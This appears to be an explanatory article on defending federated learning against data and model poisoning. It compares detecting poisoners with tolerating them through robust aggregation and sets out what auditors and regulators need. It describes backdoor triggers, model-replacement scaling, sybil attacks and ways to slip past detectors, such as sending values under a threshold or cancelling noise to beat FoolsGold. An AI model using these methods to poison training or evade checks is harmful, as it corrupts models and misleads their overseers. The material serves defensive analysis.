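# Detecting poisoners or tolerating them: defenses against data and model poisoning when decisions must be auditable

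## Poisoned contributions and the two ways to defend against them

Poisoning attacks corrupt a machine-learning model during training. An attacker tampers with the examples the model learns from, or with the model updates that outside parties send in. The risk is greatest when many parties contribute and nobody can inspect what they did. This is normally the case in federated learning, where participants such as phones, hospitals and banks keep their data and send a central server only their proposed changes to a shared model.

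McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) so that phones could train a shared model without uploading what their owners type or photograph. Google, Apple and Meta have since built production systems, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that such systems now scale to millions of devices. Organizations have also taken an interest, because the method lets hospitals train a diagnostic model together, or banks a fraud detector, without sharing their records.

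A defender against poisoning can try to find the malicious participants and remove them. Or it can combine all the contributions by a rule that limits how much harm a malicious minority can do, without identifying its members. The choice affects how well the model works and what the defender can later show an auditor, or a hospital that wants to know why the server rejected its contribution.

### One round of training

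A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them little by little. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe a typical round in five steps:

1. The server selects some participants. Phones usually qualify only while they are idle, charging and on free wi-fi.
2. The selected participants download the current parameters and a training program.
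3. Each participant runs the program on its own data and ends up with slightly different parameters. The difference between the new parameters and the old ones is its update.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them into one.
5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round begins.

On phones a model typically needs 500 to 10,000 such rounds, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each.

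The standard way to carry out step 4 is a weighted average, which McMahan and colleagues called Federated Averaging. In terms of updates it reads

new model = old model + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · uₖ

where uₖ is the update from participant k, nₖ is the number of examples that participant trained on, and n is the total over everyone in the round. A hospital with twice as many records gets twice the weight. The server cannot count the records itself, and Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, list among the known abuses participants who train on a small dataset and pass it off as a large one.

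The formula doesn't require the server to know who sent which update. McMahan and colleagues counted this as a privacy advantage, since participants could send their updates through an anonymizing network. But that anonymity also makes it harder to trace a bad update to its sender later.

### Ten hospitals, two of them malicious

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and hold the same number of records, so each has a weight of one tenth. A real update may contain millions of numbers, but each hospital here sends just one to keep the arithmetic simple.

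| Hospitals | Numbers sent |
|---|---|
| Seven honest hospitals with ordinary patients | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 |
| One honest hospital with unusual patients | 3.0 |
| Two malicious hospitals | 9, 9 |

The eight honest numbers add up to 10.0, so the honest average is 1.25, which is what the server would compute if it could identify and exclude the two poisoners. All ten numbers add up to 28, so the plain average is 2.8. The two poisoners have more than doubled the result and pushed it above what seven of the eight honest hospitals sent.

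Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no update rule based on a linear combination of the contributions can withstand even one participant who may send anything. If nine of ten hospitals send numbers that total 19, the tenth can make the average 50 by sending 481. Changing the weights in advance does not help, because the tenth hospital can make up for a smaller weight by sending a larger number.

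A real attacker rarely knows the other nine numbers, but often doesn't need them. Late in training the honest updates nearly cancel out, so an attacker who multiplies its own update by roughly the number of participants can replace the shared model with one of its choosing in a single round. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defenses, includes this attack, called "model replacement".

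Anyone who looks at the list will notice 481, so attackers accept doing less damage in order to stay hidden. Raj P V and colleagues describe many who shape their updates to resemble honest ones. The two 9s in the example are a fairly crude compromise between damage and concealment.

### What attackers change, and what they want

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples and lets the training program run as usual. The simplest version is label flipping, such as labeling tumor scans "healthy". A subtler version leaves every label correct but alters the images by amounts too small for a person to see. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update directly, by replacing it with random noise, reversing the sign of every number, or scaling it up.

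Poisoned data does its damage through the update it produces. Avent and colleagues conclude that any defense against arbitrary updates can also serve against bad data, and that data poisoning may be the more restricted threat because the attacker cannot freely choose the numbers in the update. The distinction between data and model poisoning matters more when someone has to assign blame. A hospital that sends a poisoned update may have faithfully followed the procedure on records that an outsider had corrupted. The server cannot distinguish its update from an identical one sent by a hospital that set out to cheat.

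It is also the same as a 9 caused by a software fault. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything at all, through malice or malfunction. The term comes from the study of faults in distributed computer systems. Most of the mathematics in this field concerns Byzantine participants, so it does not address intent. A defense can at best establish that an update was harmful or abnormal, which does not settle whether the sender deserves a penalty.

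Attackers also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack makes the model worse in general. A targeted attack, or backdoor, changes its behavior only on a few chosen inputs. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds only when a small visual mark appears in the picture. An attack can also combine the two aims, since an attacker might spoil the model for everyone except one group of participants.

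The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows that an operator who monitors only accuracy would catch an attack that sends random noise but very probably miss a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, models reached 71.2 percent accuracy without an attack, averaged over the defenses and training set-ups tested. Accuracy fell to 50.3 percent when malicious participants sent random noise. When they planted a backdoor by adding a trigger pattern to training images and relabeling them, accuracy was still 69.7 percent, but the models gave the attacker's chosen label to 74.2 percent of the test images that carried the trigger.

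The ten hospitals illustrate untargeted damage. A backdoor depends on how many parameters work together, and a single number cannot represent that.

### Honest participants who look suspicious

The hospital that sent 3.0 did nothing wrong. Its patients are different, so its data imply a different update. Heterogeneity means honest differences between participants' data, which make honest updates differ. The technical literature calls such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Formally, participant i draws its examples, each an input x with a label y, from a distribution Pᵢ(x, y), and the data are heterogeneous when Pᵢ and Pⱼ differ for some pair of participants. If someone redistributed all the records among the hospitals at random, the hospitals' updates would differ only by chance.

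Avent and colleagues distinguish several ways in which the distributions can differ, and all of them have plausible counterparts in medicine:

- The inputs differ, because one hospital has an older scanner.
- The labels occur at different rates, because a referral center sees more rare cancers.
- The same diagnosis looks different, because one hospital treats children.
- The same image gets a different label, because radiologists follow different conventions.
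- The hospitals hold very different quantities of data.

The server cannot tell which of these lies behind the 3.0, or whether any of them does. It receives the number without the patients.

In the example, the gap between 3.0 and 9 is visible. Two more careful attackers would close it by each sending 3.0. The plain average would then be 1.6, still well above 1.25, and the server would have three identical numbers, one honest and two malicious. No calculation on the ten numbers could tell these three apart. That would take other information, such as the hospitals' behavior in earlier rounds or a trusted set of test cases.

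*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey written with accountability in mind, identifies this blending of poisoned updates with legitimate outliers as a main reason why federated learning is hard to defend. In a benchmark that supports this explanation, Zhang and colleagues found that every defense they tested did worse against model poisoning when the data were heterogeneous, and they concluded that almost no robust defense exists for that setting. The result may not carry over to hospitals, because their experiments, like most in the field, created heterogeneity artificially by giving participants different proportions of each label. Real institutions probably differ in several ways at once, and Avent and colleagues list measuring those differences as an open problem.

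### A verdict or a bounded error

What a defense produces is the clearest way to tell the two approaches apart.

A detection-first defense takes the updates u₁, …, uₙ and labels each participant honest or malicious. The server then averages the updates of those labeled honest. With the ten hospitals, a perfect detector would label eight honest and two malicious, and the average would be exactly 1.25. An imperfect detector can label an honest participant malicious (a false positive) or a malicious one honest (a false negative). The hospital that sent 3.0 is the obvious candidate for a false positive.

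A tolerance-based defense takes the same updates and returns a single combined update, û, with a guarantee of roughly this form:

distance between û and the honest average ≤ B, provided that at most f of the n participants are malicious

A robust aggregation rule, such as the median, does this by replacing the average in step 4. The bound B depends on the rule, the size of f, and how much the honest updates differ from one another. For the ten hospitals, such a rule returns one number reasonably near 1.25, but it doesn't indicate whether any given hospital is a poisoner. The guarantee covers only distance, so a backdoor that needs just a small change to the model may fit within the bound.

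In practice, the distinction between detecting and tolerating poisoners is less clear. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects the one update closest to its neighbors and discards the others. With ten hospitals, nine would contribute nothing to the round, although nobody had accused them of anything. Krum belongs with the tolerance-based defenses if judged by its output, but a hospital it passed over round after round might well feel excluded. Other methods deliberately combine detection and tolerance. FLAME, one of the stronger performers in the benchmark, first groups the updates by direction and drops those outside the main group. It then shrinks any that are unusually large and adds random noise to remove what remains of a backdoor.

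Researchers disagree on how much it matters to identify poisoners. Raj P V and colleagues call it vital to detect adversaries and exclude them. The accountability survey instead criticizes robust aggregation for discarding statistical information that an investigator would need afterwards. Record-keeping can partly solve this problem, since a server that computes a median can also store the numbers it started from. It can't do so if the system uses secure aggregation, which is cryptography that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

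### A few institutions or millions of phones

In cross-silo federated learning, the participants are organizations, such as hospitals, that can all know each other's identities. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) puts their usual number at no more than a hundred. Each has a fixed identity and can take part in every round, so the server can track its behavior over time. The participants can sign a contract specifying what happens to a member caught cheating. They may also be business competitors, which gives some of them a motive to cheat and all of them a reason to contest an unjust exclusion.

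Very little of this holds in the cross-device case, where the participants are phones. Avent and colleagues describe populations of up to ten billion devices, which the server cannot address individually because they have no identifiers. Most devices take part only once in training a given model. A verdict therefore applies to a single update rather than a known participant, and there is hardly anyone to sanction. Enrollment is often open, so an attacker can register many fake participants and grow from a small minority into a large one.

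The number of participants also affects the stakes. If two phones send 9 in a round of a thousand, and the other 998 average 1.25, the plain average is about 1.27. Two hospitals out of ten moved it to 2.8. A single malicious participant may have little effect among phones but a large effect among institutions, so whether a verdict is correct matters more for institutions.

Checking is difficult in both settings. Daly and colleagues, drawing on experience with Google's systems, say that even the work done on participants' devices can be hard to verify, and that current systems limit what an external auditor can confirm about their privacy. Decisions about poisoning give the auditor more to check. If the server flags the hospital that sent 3.0 as a poisoner, the hospital can contest that decision, and someone must be able to give the reasons for it. If the server uses a median instead, no hospital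 is accused, but this hospital's unusual patients may have almost no influence on a model that will later be used to treat them. Which approach should an operator prefer when it must explain its decisions to people outside the system in a way they can check?

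## What auditors, regulators and excluded participants need to know

An auditor checks whether the operator followed its own rules. A regulator may get involved only after the model has harmed patients, and then needs to know why. An excluded hospital wants to know what it supposedly did wrong, and may want to be readmitted. Most of their requests amount to four questions, each of which requires different records to answer.

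| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Did the operator follow its declared procedure? | The rule and its settings, fixed before training; the software version; all updates received; the combined update |
| Whom did it exclude or down-weight, and on what grounds? | For each participant in each round, the weight applied, the score behind it and the threshold |
| Who caused a harm found later? | Every accepted update, signed by its sender; a copy of the shared model after each round |
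| Can the excluded party contest the decision? | The notice, the evidence disclosed, the party's reply, and the reviewer's decision with reasons |

### Checking the procedure

Suppose the ten hospitals' server has declared that it combines updates by taking the median, the middle value of a sorted list. With ten numbers, the median is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, here 1.0 and 1.1, so the result is 1.05. An auditor who has the ten numbers can easily repeat the calculation. If a defense uses random numbers, as FLAME does when it adds noise, the auditor also needs the seed that generated them to get the same result.

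Suppose the server has declared a detector instead, which rejects any number more than 2 away from the median and averages the rest. It drops the two 9s but keeps the 3.0 from the hospital with unusual patients, which is 1.95 from the median, and the average is 1.25. With a limit of 1.5, it would have rejected the 3.0 as well, and the average would have been 1.0. An operator who picked the limit after seeing the numbers could get either result and still show the auditor a correct calculation. The auditor therefore needs evidence of when the operator fixed the limit, such as a dated copy of the settings held by someone else.

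The operator may also cheat. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* describes dishonest servers that discard honest updates, alter the weights, or send different versions of the shared model to different participants. A log that only the server writes is weak evidence that none of this happened. If each hospital kept a signed receipt for the model it downloaded, the hospitals could at least compare receipts to see whether they had received the same version. Cryptographic proofs let an outsider check the server's calculation without seeing the updates.

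### Exclusion and its grounds

A detector lists the participants it excludes, and the operator only has to keep that list, whereas a median produces no such list. In the example, the median is 1.05, the midpoint of the values 1.0 and 1.1 sent by two hospitals. The other eight hospitals, six of them honest, affect the result only by whether their values lie above or below the middle. The operator could tell each hospital how far its value was from 1.05, but calling those eight excluded would be misleading.

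The grounds for excluding participants need as much care as the list of exclusions, because an abnormal update does not prove that its sender is a poisoner. Backdoors are even harder to prove. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) cites a result in its guide to attacks on machine learning that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. An operator who accuses a participant of planting a backdoor should therefore record that assumption along with the score. The participant may be able to show that the assumption is wrong in its case, even if the score was calculated correctly.

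### Harm that comes to light later

Suppose that a year after release, doctors notice that the hospitals' model misses a certain kind of tumor, and they suspect a backdoor. If the operator used a detector, the investigator needs the updates it accepted, because any backdoor must have come in through them. The detector's list of excluded participants is of little direct help, since rejected updates never entered the model. The investigator would need the updates just as much if the operator had used a median.

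Institutions can feasibly store their model updates. Each update to a model with 100 million parameters takes 400 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so ten hospitals would produce about 4 terabytes over 1,000 rounds. With 1,000 phones in each round, the total would be 400 terabytes, and the archive would hold updates from a very large number of private individuals.

Even a complete archive can identify only who sent a poisoned update. To find out whether a hospital cheated or was a victim, the investigator has to see which version of its data it used, who changed the labels and what software it ran. Only the hospital can keep those records, so an operator who wants them has to require them before training starts.

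### Contesting a decision

A hospital can't answer an accusation without seeing some of the evidence, and much of that evidence concerns other hospitals. To show that 3.0 was unusual, the server has to compare it with nine other numbers, and disclosing those may reveal something about competitors' patients. The server could disclose only the median and the limit, but a real attacker who learns that the limit is 2 can stay within it next time. A reviewer bound to secrecy could examine all ten numbers on the hospital's behalf, but the hospital would have to trust the reviewer.

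The hospital's best reply is probably evidence about its patients. For example, it might show that it treats mostly children by giving totals by age group instead of individual records. If the reviewer accepts this, the operator can readmit the hospital from the next round. Repairing earlier rounds is much harder, because every later update started from a model that lacked the hospital's contribution. The operator would have to repeat the training from a saved copy of the model, with everyone taking part again.

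If the operator combines contributions by taking a median, the hospital can object only to the choice of that rule. Because this objection is about the system's design, the operator can answer it once for all participants.

### How much an investigator can see

*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* classifies poisoning attacks by how easily investigators can establish what happened. To the usual descriptions of an attack it adds four dimensions:

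- Observability is how much of the relevant evidence anyone can see. The hospitals' server sees updates but no patient records, so its view is partial.
- Attribution granularity is the smallest unit to which an investigator can trace suspicious behavior. This may be a training example, a participant, a round or the server, or only the federation as a whole.
- Required audit evidence covers the records needed to verify a claim, such as the history of a dataset, training logs, signatures or cryptographic proofs.
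- Trust assumption and control point identifies where the main threat lies: with those who supply data, those who send updates, the server, or several of them in collusion.

The dimensions depend on one another. If the hospitals turn on secure aggregation, the server no longer has access to individual updates, so an investigator who could have traced a 9 to one hospital can now trace a strange total only to a round. According to the survey, investigators may be able to trace an attack completely when one company trains on data it holds itself and keeps all its logs in one place, but the same attack may be practically undetectable in a federated system.

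This is a vocabulary for comparing systems, and nobody has yet validated it on real audits. The survey uses qualitative indicators and leaves for future work the question of which records human auditors and regulators can use.

The survey's criticism that robust aggregation discards statistical information needed for forensics also rests on argument, made in a single sentence with no reported test. *RollupFL*, a proposal for auditable federated learning, makes the more cautious claim that robust aggregation usually doesn't support clear attribution or later tracing. Both descriptions fit the combined update. Nobody can recover the ten original numbers from 1.05, but nobody can recover them from the plain average of 2.8 either, so the loss comes from combining updates at all. Even if the server stores its inputs, an operator using a median may have no reason to check them, because a median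 doesn't flag suspicious updates. A detector that flags two hospitals in round 40 gives investigators a date and two places to start.

### The AI Act's duty to deal with poisoning

None of the rules considered here requires an operator to name an attacker. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the choice between detection and tolerance, because it explicitly mentions poisoning. Its main technical duties for high-risk systems fall on providers, the organizations that develop an AI system and put it on the market or into use. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, or because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. The hospitals' diagnostic model would probably fall into the second group. Annex III covers credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial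 fraud, so these duties would not apply to the banks' shared fraud detector.

Article 15(5), as quoted in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires the technical solutions for a high-risk system to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data and model poisoning. The provider must deal with an attack, but the article does not require it to identify the attacker.

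A detector fits "detect" and "respond to" most naturally, while a median fits "prevent" and "control for". A provider that relies on a median alone might therefore have to explain why it has nothing that detects attacks. It could plausibly cite the words "where appropriate" and argue that detection was unsuitable, for example because privacy protection hides the updates. Or it could monitor the model's accuracy to detect attacks without judging participants, though it would need other tests for backdoors.

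The article's wording also fits federated learning badly. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a malicious hospital in a consortium has permission to take part. It also defines model poisoning as the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. A participant who sends an invented update without altering its data tampers with neither the training data nor a pre-trained component. The list of attacks is probably not exhaustive, because the words "shall include" introduce it, and Article 15(1) separately requires an appropriate level of robustness. A regulator would likely treat invented updates as covered, though a provider could dispute this.

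These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A diagnostic model released to private clinics in early 2028 could therefore stay outside Article 15 as long as its design does not change significantly.

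### What providers will have to record

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires data governance to cover where the data came from, how the provider cleaned and aggregated them, and what gaps remain. In a federated system the provider never sees the data, so it would have to collect much of this information from the hospitals.

Article 10 also requires datasets to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, so rejecting an honest hospital can matter legally, apart from the hospital's own grievance. If the hospital that sent 3.0 was the only one treating children, and the provider intends the model for children, excluding it may leave a gap that the provider must identify and address. The same concern arises if a median repeatedly leaves that hospital's contribution without influence, but it is easier to miss because there is no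 list of exclusions. The Act allows datasets to meet the standard in combination, so no single hospital's data has to be representative by itself.

Providers must set out their choices in technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain, including the origin of the training data, the cleaning methods "(e.g. outliers detection)", the cybersecurity measures, signed test reports, and decisions about trade-offs between technical solutions. A provider would explain here why it chose a median over a detector, or the reverse. An auditor could learn the declared procedure from this documentation, but would need the log of a given round to check that the provider followed the procedure in that round.

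The EU AI Act's logging rule may not require a record of individual training contributions. *Article 12*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it reaches the market, and monitor its operation. These purposes all concern a system in use, so a provider could plausibly meet them without logging any updates from the original training. The case for logging updates is stronger if the model keeps learning after release. The European Commission's *Recital 71*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes information about training processes among the things that make a system traceable, but it refers to a description of those processes and does not mention individual contributions.

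Article 12 requires logs to identify people only for certain biometric identification systems, where the logs must identify the people who verified the results. The legislators did not write a similar rule for contributors to training.

For the systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, the July 2026 amendment lets the Office appoint outside auditors and order an operator to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary. Such an order can preserve an archive of updates, but it can't recover updates that the server deleted or never saw.

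### Guidance without legal force

NIST's guide *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is not binding. It is meant to give the field common terms and inform later standards. It presents two defenses against attacks that degrade a model's overall performance, cleaning the training data and training in a way that resists bad examples, and does not recommend one over the other. It suggests protecting cleaned datasets with mechanisms that attest to their origin and integrity. It also describes "poison forensics", which starts from an attack discovered after the model's release and traces it to the training examples that caused it. Those examples may point to a contributor, but identifying the contributor is a further step.

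NIST states that most Byzantine-resilient aggregation rules for federated learning try to identify and exclude malicious updates, and warns that determined attackers can get around them. This description fits Krum better than the median. An auditor who reads "Byzantine-resilient aggregation" in a provider's documents therefore cannot assume that a list of excluded participants exists, and should ask which rule the provider uses.

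In April 2026 the three US federal banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance for banks on the risks of relying on models. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers AI models unless they are generative or agentic, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, so it would apply to a conventional fraud detector. RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists its main themes as clear accountability, effective independent challenge, oversight of outside vendors, and documentation throughout a model's life.

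Independent challenge means that someone other than the developers questions the model and its assumptions. For a fraud detector that several banks train together, the challenger would want to know how many malicious members the defense can withstand and who tested that figure. A bank could answer with a well-documented median as easily as with a detector. The bank also faces no penalty just for falling short of the guidance. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG notes that criticism can still follow if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. A poisoned model that let large frauds through might lead to such criticism, whether or not the bank learned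 who had poisoned it.

### People have more rights than organizations

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies wherever training involves personal data. The accountability principle in Article 5(2) requires the organization in charge of the processing to follow the regulation's data protection principles and to be able to demonstrate that it does. Security is one of those principles, so an operator may have to show that it took suitable measures against tampering with personal records. It can do this with documented controls and test results. If an attack amounts to a personal data breach, the notice required under Article 33 must describe the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the response, but it need not identify the attacker.

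The same regulation discourages operators from keeping everything, because its principles also include collecting no more personal data than necessary and storing them no longer than necessary. An update that reveals something about identifiable patients or phone users may count as personal data, and an operator who archives every update in case of an investigation would have to justify both the archive and how long it is kept.

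Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to giving an excluded contributor a right to contest, but it protects only individuals. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A phone owner whose update the server drops in one round would be unlikely to qualify, since the phone still receives the same model as everyone else. Someone who earns a living by supplying training data might qualify if an automated detector closed their account and cut off their income.

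A hospital or a bank has no rights under Article 22. The AI Act's July 2026 amendment guarantees rights of defense and access to the case file to operators under investigation by the AI Office, but not to contributors an operator has excluded. An excluded organization therefore depends mainly on its contract with the consortium. If the members want notice, reasons and an independent review before anyone is excluded, they have to write those steps into the contract. They also have to decide how strong the evidence must be, which depends on what the detector measures and how it turns a score into a verdict.

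## How detection turns an update into a verdict

A detector reaches its verdict in five steps, and somebody has to make a choice at each one. For the hospital with unusual patients, which sent 3.0, the steps could look like this:

1. **Feature.** The server picks what to examine, such as the size of the update, its direction, or one layer of the model. Here it uses the only number it has.
2. **Score.** It compares the feature with something and reduces the result to one number. The distance between 3.0 and the median of 1.05 is 1.95.
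3. **Threshold.** It sets a limit for the score.
4. **Verdict.** It labels the update malicious if the score is over the limit.
5. **Sanction.** It leaves the update out of this round, gives it less weight, or expels the hospital.

The limit decides whether this detector removes the unusual hospital along with the two attackers who sent 9. A looser limit keeps the hospital, but it looks better only while the attackers keep sending 9. They can send 2.9 instead, which leaves the median at 1.05.

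| Limit | Attackers send 9 | Attackers send 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Removes both attackers and the unusual hospital; average 1.0 | Removes both attackers and the unusual hospital; average 1.0 |
| 1.9 | Removes both attackers and the unusual hospital; average 1.0 | Removes only the unusual hospital; average 1.42 |
| 2.5 | Removes only the attackers; average 1.25 | Removes nobody; average 1.58 |

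If the attackers send 2.9, no limit gives the right answer, because the honest hospital is further from the median than they are. With a limit of 1.9, the detector expels the honest hospital and keeps both poisoners. The server needs a better score, one that compares the update with something other than the current round's median. Researchers have tried the other participants' histories, the participant's own past, and data that the server trusts.

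Many of these scores look at the direction of an update and ignore its size. They use the cosine of the angle between two updates a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the updates' matching numbers, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite ways. An update with only one number has just two possible directions, up or down, so the examples of direction below give each hospital two numbers.

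### Participants who resemble each other too much

In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) considered an attacker who registers many fake participants, known as sybils. They first showed that two sybils can be enough. Ten honest participants each held images of one handwritten digit, and the two sybils held 1s labeled as 7s. The trained model classified 96.2 percent of the 1s as 7s, because only one honest participant had any 1s and the sybils outweighed it.

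Their defense, FoolsGold, starts from the idea that sybils share a goal and will therefore send updates that resemble each other more than honest updates do. It adds up everything each participant has sent so far and compares the totals:

Hᵢ = sum of all updates from participant i

cᵢⱼ = cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ)

weight of participant i = 1 − (largest cᵢⱼ over all other participants j)

Suppose two honest hospitals have totals of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two attackers have (2, 2) each. The attackers' cosine with each other is 1, so their weight is 0. But each honest hospital has a cosine of 0.71 with the attackers, which would give it a weight of only 0.29. FoolsGold corrects for this with a step called pardoning. When a party is compared with another that has a closer match elsewhere, the server multiplies their cosine by the first party's highest similarity divided by the other's. For the honest hospitals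 this gives 0.71 × 0.71 / 1 = 0.5, and a weight of 0.5. The server then divides all weights by the largest, which raises the honest hospitals to 1 and leaves the attackers at 0. A final step pushes intermediate weights toward 0 or 1, and the operator sets how strongly.

The method doesn't need to know how many attackers there are, and it still worked in a test with 990 sybils against ten honest participants. It is weakest against a single attacker, whose updates don't resemble anyone else's. In one such test, it penalized an honest participant for supposedly colluding with the attacker.

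Honest hospitals that treat similar patients might also look like colluders. Fung and colleagues varied how much the participants' data overlapped, and the attack succeeded less than 1 percent of the time in every combination. They attribute this to the random sampling of examples during training, which kept honest updates different from one another.

The FoolsGold paper also describes a way around the defense, in which one attacker adds noise to its update and the other subtracts the same noise. In the example, the attackers could send (5, −1) and (−1, 5), which still add up to (4, 4). The cosine similarity between their updates is now −0.38, and each update is more similar to one of the honest hospitals' updates than to the other attacker's. FoolsGold's formula would give all four participants full weight. If the attackers used fresh noise in every round, it would partly cancel in their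 totals, but they can reuse the same noise.

### Participants who depart from their own past

A hospital that treats children will probably send unusual updates in every round. Comparing it with its own history could spare it an accusation that a comparison with the other hospitals would bring. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, predict each participant's next update from its previous one:

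predicted update = previous update + H · (current shared model − previous shared model)

The server predicts each participant's update using H, an estimate of how updates change as the shared model changes. It measures the distance between the prediction and the update the participant sends, divides it by the total of all participants' distances, and averages the result over several rounds. If the scores fall into distinct groups, the server flags the group with the higher average.

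If the server predicts 2.9 for the unusual hospital and receives 3.0, the gap is only 0.1, however far both numbers are from the median. The method assumes that honest updates change predictably and malicious ones don't. That is plausible for an attacker who sends random noise or designs a new update every round, but less so for a hospital that trains faithfully on records with flipped labels, since its updates should be about as predictable as any other hospital's.

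Differences between honest participants also make detection harder. *FLDetector* failed to identify the malicious participants accurately in many of the experiments in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), which attributes the failures to heterogeneous data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with detectors in general, and adds that they often flag honest participants as malicious when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together.

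A much simpler score needs no updates at all. Bhaskar, B and V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, have each participant report its training loss, a measure of how badly the model fits its data. The score is the relative change since the last round:

score = |loss now − loss before| / (loss before + a tiny constant)

A hospital whose loss goes from 0.50 to 0.49 scores 0.02, and one whose loss jumps to 0.90 scores 0.80. The server flags changes above an upper limit, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags changes below a lower limit if the loss is still high, since the participant may not be training. A flagged participant contributes at a reduced weight for a fixed number of rounds, after which its weight recovers.

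An auditor could check this with a pocket calculator. But the participant reports the loss, and nothing ties that report to the update, so a poisoner can send a harmful update with an ordinary loss. Bhaskar and colleagues tested only an attacker who manipulated the reported loss, in a system of five participants, so their results provide little evidence about one who reports it unaltered.

### Agreement with data the server trusts

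Comparisons among participants have no fixed point, since any participant might be malicious. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, supply one by having the operator collect a small clean dataset, which they call the root dataset. Around 100 examples can be enough. In each round the server trains on this dataset just as a participant would, and gets an update of its own, u₀. It then handles the participants' updates in three steps:

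1. It gives participant i a trust score, TSᵢ = max(0, cos(uᵢ, u₀)).
2. It rescales every update to the same length as u₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

The first step is the "clipped" cosine. Clipping matters because an update that points the wrong way has a negative cosine, and a negative weight would still let it influence the result. The second step takes away the advantage of sending a huge update. Suppose the server's own update is (1, 0):

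| Participant | Update sent | Trust score | Update after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hospital | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Hospital with unusual patients | (0, 3) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Attacker who reverses the direction | (−9, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Attacker who partly imitates the server | (9, 12) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

*FLTrust* gives the reversed update zero weight and shrinks the imitator's update from a length of 15 to a length of 1. But it also gives zero weight to the hospital with unusual patients, while the imitator keeps a weight of 0.6. The cutoff is fixed at a right angle to the server's update, and any update at that angle or more loses all its weight, so the decision depends on which examples the operator put in the root dataset. If those examples had included children, the server's update would probably have pointed closer to the direction of the unusual hospital's.

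Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the root dataset isn't too different from the participants' data overall. They leave the server's own update out of the average because the small root dataset might be unrepresentative, and its update would then dilute the honest contributions. Their mathematical guarantee bounds the distance between the trained model and the best possible one for any number of malicious participants, but it makes the stronger assumption that all participants' data and the root data come from the same distribution. It therefore doesn't cover the unusual hospital, whose data come from a different one.

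Under the guarantee, the error that remains after long training contains a term proportional to 1/√(number of root examples), so quadrupling the root dataset halves that term.

A root dataset makes a verdict easier to explain to outsiders, because an expert can inspect the examples and judge whether they are suitable. It also lets the excluded hospital make the specific objection that the examples contain no patients like its own.

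### An outside auditor with the reference data

The operator may be unable to obtain clean data. A software company that runs the hospitals' server has no scans of its own, and privacy law may prevent it from collecting any. *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has an outside auditor hold the root dataset. The operator's server forwards every update to the auditor, which trains on that dataset, scores and rescales the updates, and returns them with their trust scores. The operator then computes the weighted average.

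The score is close to that of *FLTrust*, with two changes. First, the auditor examines only part of each update, by default the 30 percent of parameters that rank highest on a measure combining their size with their deviation from the median size among participants. This selection is meant to help because cosines distinguish updates less well when the updates contain millions of numbers. Second, participants apply a correction during training that makes honest updates more alike, so an update that still stands out is more likely to be an attack.

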